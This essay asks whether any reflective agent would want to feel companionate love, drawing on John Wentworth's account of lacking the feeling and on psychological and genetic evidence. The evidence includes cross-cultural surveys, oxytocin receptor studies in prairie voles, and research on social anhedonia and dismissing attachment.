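# Would Any Reflective Agent Want to Feel Companionate Love?

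## What the question means

Companionate love is the warm, lasting affection that people feel for those whose lives are intertwined with their own, such as a parent, a spouse or an old friend. Many people who feel it assume that anyone who didn't would want to. The researcher John Wentworth believes he lacks the feeling, and readers predictably ask whether he would choose to feel it if he could. In *But You’d Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?*, published in November 2025, he answered no. He imagined a button that would give him ordinary receptors for oxytocin, the hormone to which he attributes the feeling. He regarded the button much as he regards a syringe of heroin, because he expected the new feeling to crowd out what he values now. He wrote that people's most treasured values are "not actually that universal or convergent".

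Whether he is right depends a good deal on what "love" and "convergent" mean.

### Companionate love and its neighbours

The term "companionate love" comes from social psychology. In 1969 Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Hatfield, who then published as Elaine Walster, divided love between partners into passionate and companionate love. Hendriksen's *Can Love Actually Last?* describes passionate love as the obsession of the first months or years, and companionate love as the care and affection that follow, closer to a deep friendship. Hatfield and Susan Sprecher drew the contrast again in 1986, and *Passionate and companionate love*, a UNCW teaching handout based on their work, describes companionate love as "the possession of intimacy rather than longing for it".

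Robert Sternberg, another psychologist, gave a similar account in his triangular theory of 1986. He divides love into intimacy (closeness, trust and caring), passion, and commitment, which is a conscious decision to keep the relationship going. High and low levels of each give eight types, and companionate love is the type with high intimacy, high commitment and little passion. Bode (2026), in *Use of the term “romantic love” in the evolutionary social and behavioral sciences*, knows of little research that confirms the eight combinations, so the theory works better as a description than as a finding. Commitment is also an awkward part of the definition, because people can decide to stay together without feeling any warmth. Wentworth stayed in one relationship for ten years, partly because staying was easier than leaving. He thinks he lacks the affection, which Sternberg counts as part of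 intimacy.

Both schemes describe couples. Companionate love here also includes love for family and friends, so most of the psychological evidence covers only part of it. In *On Romantic Love*, the philosopher Brogaard (2015) describes companionate or attachment love as warm, secure and steady, and thinks much of her account of romantic love also applies to the love of parents and friends. That is a reasonable working assumption, though a person might feel companionate love for a brother and never for a partner.

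Four other things go by the name of love, or pass for it, and a person without companionate love could have all of them.

Passionate love is the intense, often obsessive longing for one particular person. A student feels it when she cannot follow a lecture because somebody hasn't answered her message. Bode complains that researchers use "romantic love" sometimes for this state alone and sometimes for any love in a couple. One of his examples, a 2024 review of brain scans, bears on the heroin comparison. The review tested whether romantic love resembles addiction and found few similarities. But it included people who had been with their partners for years or even decades, while the addiction theory, as Bode points out, was always about the early, intense state. It therefore matters which kind of love people have in mind when they compare love to a drug.

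Sexual desire is also different, because a person may feel it for a stranger they have no wish to know. Ordinary speakers readily make this distinction. In a study described in a Macmillan textbook, 87% of undergraduates saw a difference between "being in love" with a person and "loving" one, and picked out sexual attraction as the difference.

Compassion for strangers is also different from companionate love. A woman who sends money after an earthquake may be moved by what she saw on the news, but she shares no life with the people she helps and will never meet them. Loving conduct is different too, because it doesn't require the feeling. A son might visit his mother in her care home every Sunday, bring the biscuits she likes and argue with the doctors on her behalf out of duty, without feeling any warmth, and she may never know. Someone who doesn't want to feel companionate love may therefore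 still want to be kind and reliable.

### Wanting, and wanting to want

Philosophers call something a terminal value if a person wants it for its own sake, and an instrumental value if the person wants it because it helps them get something else. Money is instrumental for most people. Love is usually both. A man wants his wife's company for its own sake, and also because living with her helps him sleep and halves his rent.

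A second-order desire is a desire about which desires to have. A commenter on Wentworth's essay gives the example of someone who doesn't enjoy exercise and hears of a pill that would make her enjoy it, and of the health and energy she would gain. In the commenter's version, she turns the pill down because she has seen athletes injure themselves and exercise to the exclusion of everything else. Suppose instead that she wants the pill for the sake of her health. She doesn't yet want to exercise for its own sake, but she wants to become a person who does, for an instrumental reason. The choice to press the button has the same structure. Pressing it would give a person a new terminal value, but the decision to press it has to come from values the person already holds.

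A reflective agent can look over their own desires and choose to keep some, drop some or add some. A dog can't consider whether to keep wanting dinner. A reflective agent can also have a feeling without valuing it. Another commenter argued that an emotion counts as an outside influence until the person who has it accepts it as part of themselves. If so, a person who is capable of love, or even feels it strongly, still has to decide whether to value it.

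### Four things "convergent" can mean

A convergent value is one that agents with different starting desires would all come to hold if they reflected well. A contingent value is one that an agent holds because of a particular history or make-up, and could have lacked without any mistake in reasoning. In conversation, though, people call love universal or convergent on at least four grounds:

1. Love is widespread. Nearly all humans value it.
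2. Love evolved more than once, in separate lines of descent.
3. Love is useful for many different goals.
4. Any agent would come to want love on reflection, whatever that agent wanted at the start.

Wentworth largely grants that love is widespread, and he thinks it is typically the strongest single component of a person's values. He disputes the idea that reflection leads everyone to it. That idea is much more specific than the view that reflection leads everyone to some shared value. One commenter who gave weight to the possibility of convergent values doubted that companionate love would be among them, because it seemed too specific to humans, and thought pleasure was a better candidate.

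The taste for sweetness shows that a trait can be widespread, useful and repeatedly evolved without it following that every reflective agent would want it. Nearly every human likes sugar. The liking evolved more than once. The ancestors of today's birds lost the sweet receptor that mammals use, and hummingbirds later came to taste nectar with a receptor that had once detected savoury food. The liking is useful because it steers an animal towards energy, which it needs whatever its other goals. Suppose that a woman has never been able to taste sweetness. She eats well, she knows that other people enjoy cake, and a doctor offers her a treatment. She might accept out of curiosity, or decline because she doesn't want to start craving cake. If she declined, it is hard to say what mistake she would be making.

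The inference fails for a different reason on each ground. The number of people who like sugar doesn't show whether she should like it too. Evolution explains how animals came to like sugar, but natural selection favours traits that help animals leave descendants, and she may care about other things. Usefulness does give her a reason to like sugar, but that reason no longer holds if she can get her energy some other way or if the side effects are bad enough.

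Love may still have a worth that sweetness lacks. If so, the claim that everyone would want love has to be based on that worth, and the number of people who already want it adds little support.

### How widespread love is

Some of the best evidence that companionate love is widespread comes from places far from the universities where psychologists usually recruit. In *Love Components in Free-Choice and Arranged Marriages Among Five Non-Western Populations*, Sorokowski, Groyecka-Bernard and colleagues (2024) questioned 598 married people in five societies between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 365 were in arranged marriages, where someone else had chosen the spouse. Participants heard sixteen statements based on Sternberg's components of love, such as "I view my relationship with my partner as permanent", and rated each from 1 (no love) to 3 (certain love). The table gives the average scores for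 free-choice marriages before the slash and arranged marriages after it.

| Society | People | Intimacy | Passion | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhotiya (Himalayas) | 110 | 2.99 / 2.94 | 2.94 / 2.83 | 3.00 / 3.00 |
| Igbo (Nigeria) | 98 | 2.81 / 2.87 | 2.68 / 2.74 | 2.84 / 2.89 |
| Kimeru (Kenya) | 124 | 2.86 / 2.74 | 2.79 / 2.88 | 2.78 / 2.84 |
| Meru (Tanzania) | 118 | 2.52 / 2.75 | 2.29 / 2.56 | 2.60 / 2.77 |
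| Tsimane' (Bolivia) | 148 | 2.71 / 2.51 | 2.56 / 2.46 | 2.80 / 2.70 |

Intimacy is high in all five societies, and when Sorokowski and colleagues pooled the data, they found no significant difference in intimacy between the two kinds of marriage. This makes it hard to argue that closeness between spouses is a by-product of Western courtship.

These figures need careful interpretation. All 110 Bhotiya participants gave the highest possible answers on commitment, which may reflect great devotion or a tendency to tell a visiting researcher what a good spouse would say. The participants were volunteers, and the Meru sample was all women. Passion was also high, so in Sternberg's terms many of these marriages combine passion with intimacy and commitment, rather than having companionate love alone. The most serious limit for this question is that a group's average can be high even if a few members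 feel almost nothing. Among the Tsimane' in arranged marriages, intimacy averaged 2.51 with a standard deviation of 0.49, so some people may have reported much less.

A larger survey supports the same conclusion about individuals. Sorokowski, Kowal and colleagues (2023), in *Modernization, collectivism, and gender equality predict love experiences in 45 countries*, analysed answers from 9,474 people. Reported love rose with a country's level of development, up to a fairly high threshold, and then tended to fall. But after the researchers allowed for development, climate and a few other factors, only about 3.5% of the remaining variation in overall love scores was between countries. The rest was between people in the same country, though some of it was no doubt noise in the questionnaire.

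These surveys measure whether people feel love, which is different from whether they value it. In *Love as a Commitment Device*, Kowal, Bode and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring that value. They asked 86,310 people in 90 countries to imagine someone who had every quality they desired but with whom they were not in love, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to marry that person. On average people were unwilling. Ratings of love's importance were high in nearly every country and lowest in Ghana, Morocco and Iran. However, the sample was mostly well educated, and "in love" suggests passion at least as much as steady affection. The evidence that nearly all humans value companionate love is therefore good but indirect, and none of these studies tested what a person who lacks the feeling would want after careful thought.

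### Wanting it, gaining from it, having reason for it

"You'd want to feel it, right?" can express three different thoughts.

The claim that any reflective agent would want to feel companionate love could mean three things. The first is that the agent would choose the capacity if offered it. This is a psychological prediction, which we could in principle test by asking people. The second is that the agent would be better off with the feeling. Brogaard has something like this in mind when she calls love a basic human need, on a par with thirst and hunger. A commenter made a similar point to Wentworth, saying that the rest of his brain had evolved alongside a working oxytocin receptor, so having one would probably do him good, even though what evolution selects for is not the same as what he wants. The third is that the agent has reason to feel love, meaning that something counts in favour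 of it whether or not the agent cares.

Wanting something, having reason to want it, and being better off with it are different things. A gambler wants to bet but would be better off if he didn't. A new father who feels nothing for his daughter may have reason to want to love her for her sake, even if he would worry less without that love. Wentworth's refusal bears directly only on the claim about desire. He could be sincere in not wanting the feeling and still be wrong about whether it would improve his life. Showing that it would improve his life also wouldn't show that he would choose it, because people don't always choose what is good for them.

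### The argument for convergence

The belief that he would want love if only he understood it is usually a hunch. As an argument, it needs premises that lead from an experience to a desire and from the desire to a reason:

1. A person who doesn't feel companionate love lacks only the experience of it. Their reasoning, and their grasp of everything else that matters to the choice, are in order.
2. With full knowledge, including knowledge of what love is like from the inside, that person would want to feel it.
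3. What a person would want with full knowledge is what that person has reason to choose now.
4. Therefore a person who doesn't feel companionate love has reason to choose to feel it now.

The argument shows convergence in the strong sense only if premise 2 holds for every reflective agent, whatever that agent cares about to begin with. If the premise holds only for most humans, so does the conclusion, and Wentworth may be an exception.

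The word "only" in premise 1 matters because lacking an experience is different from lacking the capacity for it. Someone who has never eaten a mango can gain the experience with one bite, but giving a sense of taste to someone who has none changes the person who will then judge the mango.

Premise 3 gets its appeal from cases like that of a walker who is about to cross a footbridge and doesn't know that its planks are rotten. If he knew, he would want to go round, so he already has reason to. But he wanted all along to get home safely, and the facts about the bridge affect only how he should do that. If Wentworth, with full knowledge of love, would see that it serves something he already wants, the premise applies to him as easily as to the walker. If full knowledge would instead give him a desire that nothing in his present values supports, premise 3 needs a defence that the footbridge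 case doesn't provide.

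## Whether the capacity for love can be missing

The button makes sense only if companionate love is a single capacity that a person can lack while the rest of the mind works, and that someone could switch on by repairing one part. Wentworth thinks that part is his oxytocin receptors, the proteins on the surface of cells that oxytocin attaches to and acts through. He thinks they work badly or not at all. He has fairly good evidence that he lacks the feeling but weaker evidence that the receptors are the cause, and experiments on voles weaken the case for that cause further.

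### What Wentworth noticed

Many couples around Wentworth seemed happy in relationships that looked awful to him, and he couldn't see what made them worth the trouble. When he asked some people what they got from such relationships, the top answer was "intimacy". He had assumed the word stood for a cluster of practical benefits.

After Wentworth had published a few pieces about this, a reader suggested that he might feel little companionate love and might be confusing it with something else he felt. He didn't recognise the physical sensations of love that the reader described, or those that a few other people described when he asked. The idea also fitted his childhood. He hadn't reacted to the deaths of pets in the usual way, and he had wanted to get away from his parents at a younger age than most children do.

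The puzzlement is weak evidence, because some relationships really are awful and the people in them may be pretending otherwise. The unfamiliar descriptions are stronger evidence, but people describe feelings badly. Two sisters who love each other equally might describe it differently, one as warmth in the chest and the other as nothing bodily. A person could also have a feeling so faintly that he never learned to recognize it. But Wentworth does report crushes and infatuation, so he isn't describing a general numbness. If he is right about himself, he has passionate love without companionate love, which is the kind of selective absence that the button requires.

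### The receptor gene

Wentworth guessed that the cause was in his oxytocin signalling, and he had his whole genome sequenced. He first checked the gene for the oxytocin receptor, which is much bigger than the gene for oxytocin itself and so more likely to contain a damaging mutation.

Wentworth found one letter missing from a gene in his own DNA. A cell reads a gene in groups of three letters, each of which specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. A missing letter shifts the grouping of all the letters after it, which geneticists call a frameshift. Wentworth's frameshift starts 42 amino acids into a protein of 389, so nearly nine-tenths of the protein would come out wrong. A reading error is unlikely because the machine had read that stretch of DNA many times, and he found no frameshifts in the other genes he checked. He had also chosen this gene before he looked at it,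 which makes the discovery more striking than if he had searched thousands of genes for a broken one.

But people have two copies of the gene, and only one of Wentworth's has the deletion. Cells usually destroy the messenger RNA made from a frameshifted gene, so the broken copy contributes almost nothing. The other copy still works, which leaves about half the normal number of receptors, though the number could be closer to normal if cells respond to the shortage by making more. Wentworth says that losing half usually matters little for this kind of signal.

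His explanation therefore works only if the second copy is damaged too. He has some substitutions in the gene, places where one letter has replaced another, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structure, predicted that a couple of them are quite harmful. If those substitutions are on the copy without the deletion, he may have no working copy. If they are on the same copy as the deletion, they make no difference, because that copy is already broken and the other one is healthy.

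Ordinary sequencing can't settle this. The machine reads DNA in short pieces, which software stitches together, and the two copies are so alike that the software can't determine which one a piece came from. Wentworth hoped to find the answer in his parents' genomes. One parent turned out to carry the deletion. If the substitutions had appeared only in the other parent, he would have known that they were on his second copy, but both parents carried them.

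If Wentworth has a single set of substitutions and it is on his second copy, as his explanation requires, the family results imply that one of his parents has the same damaging combination. The parent who passed on the deletion also carries the substitutions. They must be on that parent's other copy, because Wentworth inherited the copy with the deletion without them. If the combination abolishes companionate love, this parent shouldn't feel it either. One commenter asked Wentworth whether either parent seemed unusual in this way. Another argued that if neither did, the mutations probably don't do much damage.

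Long-read sequencing would show whether the deletion and the substitutions occur together, because it reads pieces of DNA long enough to include both. A commenter estimated that reading just the relevant region would cost about $15 once someone had prepared the DNA. When someone made a similar suggestion, Wentworth replied that this would be his next step if he decided to put more effort into the question. When he wrote about the button in *But You’d Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?*, he still called his receptors "probably-dysfunctional". Even a clear result would leave some doubt, because AlphaFold's output is a prediction. To find out whether the altered protein works, someone would have to make it and test whether oxytocin binds to it and sets off a response.

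Wentworth and a couple of other people also tried an oxytocin nasal spray, and none of them noticed anything beyond what they might have imagined. He thinks this shows little, because people with ordinary receptors typically call the spray's effects subtle, and he doubts that oxytocin taken through the nose reaches the relevant brain circuits. A commenter who bought some after reading his account took 24 units and also felt nothing. Because nearly everyone reports little or no effect, the spray can't be used to identify people whose receptors are broken.

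### Why oxytocin looked necessary

The idea that love depends on oxytocin comes largely from studies of prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting bonds with their mates and raise their young together. Researchers measure the bond with a partner preference test. They house a vole with a mate for some hours or days, then tether the mate in one chamber and a stranger of the opposite sex in another. The vole can move freely between them, usually for three hours, while researchers record how long it huddles with each.

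In the 1990s, drug experiments with this test made oxytocin look essential. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a review of research on the species, reports that females preferred a partner to a stranger after researchers infused oxytocin into their brains. The preference didn't form when the researchers also infused a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor. Prairie voles also have far more oxytocin binding in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, than closely related voles that don't form pair bonds.

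Wentworth assigns companionate love to oxytocin and crushes to vasopressin, a closely related hormone, though he told a commenter that this was a vague memory and could easily be wrong. According to the same review, blocking a vasopressin receptor before mating can prevent male prairie voles from forming a partner preference. Vasopressin therefore seems to take part in lasting bonds as well, at least in voles.

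Drugs are also imprecise. They never perfectly mimic the substance they replace, and they can affect cells that the researchers meant to leave alone, according to Stanford Medicine's *Looking for love in all the wrong hormones* (2023). A drug that stops voles from bonding might do so partly by acting on something other than the oxytocin receptor.

### Voles that never had the receptor

In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by disabling the gene itself. They used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen places, to breed three separate lines of voles without the receptor. One line had a single extra letter near the start of the gene, which causes a frameshift much like Wentworth's, except that these voles had it in both copies. They then applied a radioactive compound that normally sticks to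 the receptor, and it did not stick in the voles' brains.

Each vole lived with an ordinary mate for a week before the partner preference test. Across the three lines, Berendzen and colleagues compared 106 voles without the receptor to 106 ordinary ones. In every line, males and females without the receptor huddled more with their partners than with strangers, and their preference was about as strong as that of ordinary voles. They also generally attacked strangers more than partners, although males in one line showed no clear difference. The Scientist's *Monogamous Rodents Don’t Need “Love Molecule” To Pair Up* reports that the team had expected the bonds to weaken at least somewhat.

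Mothers without the receptor did wean fewer pups from each litter, and the pups were lighter, probably because they got less milk. The mothers still cared for their pups as attentively as other mothers did. The effect is more severe in mice, where all the pups of a mother without the receptor die soon after birth.

Removing the receptor did much less than blocking it, perhaps because the drugs had effects of their own or because the voles compensated for the missing receptor. The drug experiments blocked the receptor in adults that had grown up with it, whereas the CRISPR voles had never had it, and their brains may have come to rely on other pathways. Berendzen and colleagues looked for increases in oxytocin and vasopressin and found none, but they couldn't exclude subtler changes. Oxytocin can also act through a vasopressin receptor, so it might have supported the bonds that way.

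The CRISPR voles are a better comparison for Wentworth's explanation than the drug experiments, because if his receptors don't work, they have never worked, and his brain has had the same opportunity to compensate. He could fairly reply that humans may be less able to compensate than voles, since even mice and voles differ. But the drug experiments may not apply to humans either, and without the animal research there would be much less reason to suspect oxytocin.

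### Strangers and friends

Later experiments found that the receptor still affects bonding. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, tested voles sooner, at about the time ordinary voles begin to prefer their partners, which for males was after five days together. All ten ordinary males preferred their partners. Of nine males without the receptor, five strongly preferred their partners, three strongly preferred the stranger, and one was in between.

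Long and colleagues also recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens. In the five faithful males without the receptor, activity was higher with the partner than with the stranger. Their activity with the partner was also higher than in ordinary males. So the partner could strongly affect the reward system even in males without the receptor. In the three males that preferred strangers, activity hardly differed between the two females.

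The results for females are harder to interpret. After six hours together, ten females without the receptor preferred their partners as clearly as eight ordinary females did, and they tended to avoid the stranger. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, females without the receptor showed no preference after six hours, and after longer with their partners they were friendlier towards strangers than ordinary females were. Groups this small can easily produce conflicting results, and Long and colleagues urge caution about some of the patterns in males for that reason. They propose that oxytocin isn't strictly necessary for a partner preference but may help it form sooner. That would explain why the drugs had an effect and why voles without the receptor usually bond after a week.

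Prairie voles also form selective bonds with companions they don't mate with. Black, Komatsu and colleagues found in *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships* that voles without the oxytocin receptor were less selective about these companions. Friendship may therefore depend on the receptor more than pairing does. If something similar holds in people, someone whose receptor doesn't work might love a spouse deeply but never have a close friend.

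All these experiments measure behaviour, and nobody knows what a vole feels. A vole without the receptor might be like the dutiful son, huddling with its mate without whatever warmth an ordinary vole has. Wentworth could use this to defend his explanation, but the older drug experiments measured the same kind of behaviour. If huddling isn't evidence of feeling, those experiments don't connect oxytocin with the feeling either.

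### The evidence from people

Researchers can't delete the oxytocin receptor in people, so the human evidence is less direct. Wright (2011), in *Measuring monogamy*, reported on a study of oxytocin and romantic relationships and described the association as "subtle at best". Doctors have also given oxytocin, or drugs that act on its receptor, to people with psychiatric conditions that affect attachment and social understanding, such as autism. Berendzen and colleagues describe the results as mixed.

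Trials that give people oxytocin are a poor test of Wentworth's idea because most participants have working receptors. If a trial fails, the dose may not have reached the right part of the brain, or the participants' difficulties may have had nothing to do with a shortage of oxytocin. The failure wouldn't show what happens to someone whose cells can't respond to oxytocin at all.

### One capacity or several

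The button assumes that love for parents, partners and friends all depends on one thing. *Love, lust, and physical intimacy* (2025) offers some support for this, proposing that the mechanisms that bonded mothers to their offspring later evolved to bond sexual partners too. If the two kinds of love still share parts, damage to a shared part could affect both. That would fit Wentworth's account, in which the feeling seems to have been absent in childhood as well as later.

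But some parts of the capacity for love can fail while others keep working, even if they evolved together. Voles without the oxytocin receptor usually still choose a partner, but some males stray, friendships become less selective and nursing suffers. A researcher quoted in Drug Discovery News' *Animals build social relationships without oxytocin receptors* said that oxytocin "isn’t this plus or minus switch". A real device that gave someone companionate love might need to change several systems, and it might produce love for a child before love for a friend.

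### What depends on the cause

If long-read sequencing showed that both of Wentworth's copies of the receptor gene were damaged, and a laboratory confirmed that neither produced a working receptor, his explanation would be more likely. He would still need to explain why his brain hadn't found another way to bond, as the voles' brains apparently did. If he turned out to have one healthy copy, the receptor explanation would probably fail, but his report about his feelings would be as credible as before, because he had failed to recognise other people's descriptions of love before he looked at any DNA. Similarly, a woman's report that she can't smell is just as credible whether she was born without the sense or lost it after a blow to the head.

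Whether he would want the feeling therefore doesn't depend on his genome, since anyone can stipulate a button that works by some other means. But the cause does affect what a real button would have to do. Long and colleagues think that growing up without the receptor may change how attachment circuits develop. If so, giving an adult ordinary receptors might do very little, because the circuits they normally act on would have developed differently.

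The cause also affects how well the argument for convergence applies to Wentworth. Its first premise is that a person without companionate love lacks only the experience. One commenter suspected that bad relationships had partly suppressed their own capacity for romance, which suggests that the capacity can be dormant. If Wentworth's is dormant, he is like the person who has never eaten a mango, and the right circumstances might give him the experience. If he doesn't have the capacity, the premise is false in his case.

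## What people who feel little love say they want

People hope that someone who has never felt companionate love would want to feel it. In *But You’d Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?*, Wentworth replies, "Empirically, that is just not what happens." He presents this as a factual claim, and the evidence he gives is his own case.

His reaction to an imaginary button may show that some people who lack love don't want it, but he would need evidence about many people to show that this is typical. He also writes that pressing the button might be interesting as an experiment, just to see what the feeling is like, so he isn't entirely uninterested.

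Psychologists have studied several groups of people who seem to want little closeness or to take little pleasure in it. These groups differ from one another and from Wentworth, as do the people within each group. Researchers have mostly asked them whether they want company or relationships, but the question about the button concerns second-order desire.

### Not wanting closeness and fearing it

Psychiatrists diagnose schizoid personality disorder in people who are persistently detached from others and show little emotion around them. Zimmerman's *Schizoid Personality Disorder (ScPD)* gives a median prevalence estimate of 0.9%, though it may be as high as 3.1%. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, lists seven signs. The first, as quoted in Macmillan's *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for Schizoid Personality Disorder*, is that a person "neither desires nor enjoys close relationships, including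 being part of a family". Others include almost always choosing solitary activities and appearing indifferent to praise or criticism.

People with avoidant personality disorder also keep away from others, but for a different reason. According to Macmillan's *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for Avoidant Personality Disorder*, they hold back unless they are sure of being liked, and they worry a lot about criticism and rejection. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* describes them as intensely wanting relationships but fearing other people's judgment. Two colleagues might turn down every lunch invitation, one because she would rather read and the other because she wants to go but is afraid of saying something stupid.

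The schizoid diagnosis doesn't prove that people who don't enjoy closeness also don't want it, because a lack of desire for closeness is part of the definition. The criterion also puts desire and enjoyment in a single phrase, but the question about love depends on separating them. And a doctor needs to find only four of the seven signs, so a person could receive the diagnosis and still want a close relationship.

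The diagnosis does show that doctors meet people who express no wish for closeness over many years. Zimmerman writes only that these patients "seem" to have no such desire, and adds that on the rare occasions when they feel comfortable enough to open up, they admit to feeling pain, especially in social interactions. *Loneliness in Personality Disorders* describes a study of 336 psychiatric patients and controls in which people with more schizoid signs tended to be lonelier. Lonely people usually want more or better company than they have. However, the correlation covers people with few schizoid signs as well as people with many. Other conditions may also explain some of it, since up to half of people with the diagnosis have had at least one episode of major depression.

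Zimmerman also says that these patients may not be motivated to change, because other people don't interest them. This comes closer to the question about the button, but a patient could reasonably decline months of training in social skills with an uncertain result and still press a button that worked at once. Nobody has published a controlled study of whether any therapy or drug works. Doctors also see a skewed selection of people, because someone who is content alone has little reason to make an appointment.

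The diagnosis may not describe a distinct condition. EBSCO notes that the World Health Organization removed it as a separate category from ICD-11, the latest edition of its own manual. This is another reason not to treat everyone who has received the diagnosis as the same type of person.

### A week in the lives of 245 students

Many people who take little pleasure in company have no diagnosis. Psychologists call the trait social anhedonia and measure how strongly people in the general population have it. *When the Need to Belong Goes Wrong* (Brown, Silvia and colleagues, 2007) compared it with social anxiety, in which people want company but fear humiliation or rejection.

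The study included 245 American undergraduates, 184 of them women, with an average age of 19.5. The students filled in questionnaires on both traits and then carried handheld computers for a week. Eight times a day, between noon and midnight, the device prompted them to record whether they were alone, how they felt and whether they would rather be alone or with others. On average, each student answered 41 times. This method, called experience sampling, records what people want at the moment, so it relies less on memory and self-image.

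The table gives the results for students who scored higher on each trait, after Brown and colleagues had taken the other trait into account.

| In daily life | Higher social anhedonia | Higher social anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent alone | More | No clear difference |
| Wish to be alone when with others | Stronger | Stronger |
| Wish for company when alone | Weaker | No clear difference |
| Sense of distance when with others | Greater | No clear difference |
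| Positive mood | Lower | Lower |
| Negative mood | No clear difference | Higher |

Anxious students wanted to escape mainly from people they didn't feel close to. Students with more social anhedonia wanted to be alone and, once alone, to stay that way. They didn't say they were alone because others had rejected them. Their preference for solitude isn't surprising, since Brown and colleagues measured social anhedonia with fifteen questions about lack of interest in people. But the students also reported this preference during ordinary afternoons, so it was more than an opinion about themselves.

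Students were generally in a better mood in company than alone, and better still with people they felt close to. Surprisingly, Brown and colleagues found no significant sign that either pattern was weaker in students with more social anhedonia. Much like other students, they also wanted solitude less when they felt close to the person they were with. So people who seldom want company may still enjoy it about as much as others do. But students may have looked for company when they were already cheerful, in which case company wouldn't explain the better mood.

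A second week-long study had different results. In *The social world of the socially anhedonic*, Kwapil, Silvia and colleagues found that people high in social anhedonia felt more positive emotion and less negative emotion when they were alone. They tended to be alone by choice, and when they were with others, they were usually in larger, less intimate groups. Kwapil and colleagues concluded that they genuinely preferred solitude.

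If Brown and colleagues' figures are right, a student who prefers solitude may be misjudging what would cheer her up, but if Kwapil and colleagues' are right, her preference fits her moods. The difference in company may explain part of the conflict, because someone who mostly meets others in large groups has few chances to find out whether she would enjoy an evening with one close friend.

Neither study can show what someone without any companionate love would want. High scorers on these questionnaires enjoy company less than other people do, but most probably enjoy it somewhat, and someone who has felt a little warmth already has an idea of what more would be like. Some high scorers may also differ from other people in ways well beyond love. Brown and colleagues mention an earlier ten-year study in which 24% of socially anhedonic participants developed schizophrenia or a related illness,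 compared with 1% of controls. Barkus and Badcock (2019), in *A Transdiagnostic Perspective on Social Anhedonia*, reviewed the trait in conditions from depression to autism and concluded that its nature varies between them. The argument for convergence begins with a person who lacks only the experience of love, and it's unclear how many high scorers fit that description.

### People who say they don't need closeness

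People can also be wrong about what they want, or hide it. Psychologists call it "dismissing attachment" when people say they are comfortable without close relationships and prefer not to depend on anyone. By one estimate, about 18% of people fit this description. Carvallo and Gabriel (2006), in *No Man Is an Island*, asked whether such people lack the desire for closeness or have learned to suppress it because they expect rejection.

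The answer mattered because the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary had proposed in 1995 that all human beings have a basic need to belong. Carvallo and Gabriel point out that if 18% of people were comfortable without food and water, nobody would call hunger and thirst basic needs. They thought rejecting people in a laboratory would be a poor test, because people with a dismissing attachment style may be practised at shutting out that kind of hurt, so they gave participants good news instead.

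In the first experiment, 131 students believed they were about to join a chat room with three other people, who didn't actually exist. The students exchanged short questionnaires with these supposed partners and ranked them, believing they were being ranked in return. Some students were then told that all three had ranked them first, while the rest were told nothing about their ranking. Among highly dismissing students, those who heard the news reported higher self-esteem than those who didn't. They also reported better mood, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.085, above the usual threshold of 0.05). Students low in dismissing attachment showed no such improvement.

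Being picked first might simply make a person feel capable, so Carvallo and Gabriel ran a second experiment with 115 students. Everyone took a fake personality test and received the same high score on an invented trait called "surgency". One group had read that the trait predicts many friends and lasting, fulfilling romances, another that it predicts professional achievement, and a third had read nothing about it. Highly dismissing students who had read that the trait predicts good relationships were in a better mood, and happier with themselves, than highly dismissing students who had read nothing about it. Reading that it predicts achievement made no clear difference.

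Carvallo and Gabriel conclude that dismissing people strongly desire acceptance but deny it. Their results don't establish this, because people often enjoy good news about things they never wanted. A man with no wish to act might be delighted to hear that a director had asked for him, and still turn down the part. The students also learned only that others liked them or would like them, and a person can enjoy being loved without wishing to feel love for anyone. And "highly dismissing" meant only that a student agreed more than most with a single statement about closeness and independence, so many of these students may have felt ordinary love for their families.

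Still, the experiments are a good reason not to take "I don't need anyone" at face value. Nobody can rule out from a distance that Wentworth is in the same position. But he doesn't claim to be indifferent to whether people like him, and he came to his view because he didn't recognise other people's descriptions of love. Anyone who thinks he is suppressing a wish for love would need evidence beyond his refusal.

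Carvallo and Gabriel say that finding normal people without a need to belong would prove the need isn't universal. The students with high social anhedonia look like good candidates. Brown and colleagues describe social anhedonia as a deficit in this need, and find it in people without diagnosable disorders. Kwapil and colleagues, however, treat it as an exception that supports the rule that the need is universal. If psychologists count people as abnormal because they lack the need, they will never find a counterexample.

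### Wanting to be warmer, and wanting romance

Agreeableness is the tendency to be considerate, cooperative and warm. *Construct Validity of the Need to Belong Scale* reports nine studies of a questionnaire about how much people want acceptance and belonging. Less agreeable people tended to want them less, which fits Wentworth's view better than the idea that they secretly long for them. But the questionnaire is about acceptance rather than love, and people low in agreeableness can still love others deeply.

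Asking disagreeable people whether they want to change would be more direct, but a yes could mean several things. A man who says he'd like to be kinder may only want fewer arguments at work. The same problem arises with psychopathic traits, which include callousness, shallow emotion and impulsiveness in a mix that varies from person to person. Someone with many of these traits might want to be less impulsive because he has lost two jobs over it, but have no interest in deeper feelings. He might also say what he thinks a psychologist or a parole board wants to hear. His answer would bear on the button only if he were asked about affection by itself.

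Researchers could ask aromantic people, who feel little or no romantic attraction, whether they would choose to feel romantic love if they could. That question is much more like the one about the button, but it concerns a different feeling. An aromantic person may love friends and family deeply, while Wentworth reports crushes but no lasting affection. If most aromantic people said no, that would show that people can knowingly decline a feeling their friends treasure, but not that anyone would decline companionate love, which many aromantic people already have. The result would depend on whom the researchers asked. People in aromantic groups have found a word for themselves and others who share it, and may be more content than someone who has never told anybody.

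### Losing love and never having had it

People who have lost the feeling of love often want it back. A father with depression may feel nothing when his children run to meet him at the door, and hate that. Some people who take antidepressants find that their affection has faded along with their distress. Some new parents wait for a rush of love that doesn't come, and are ashamed to say so.

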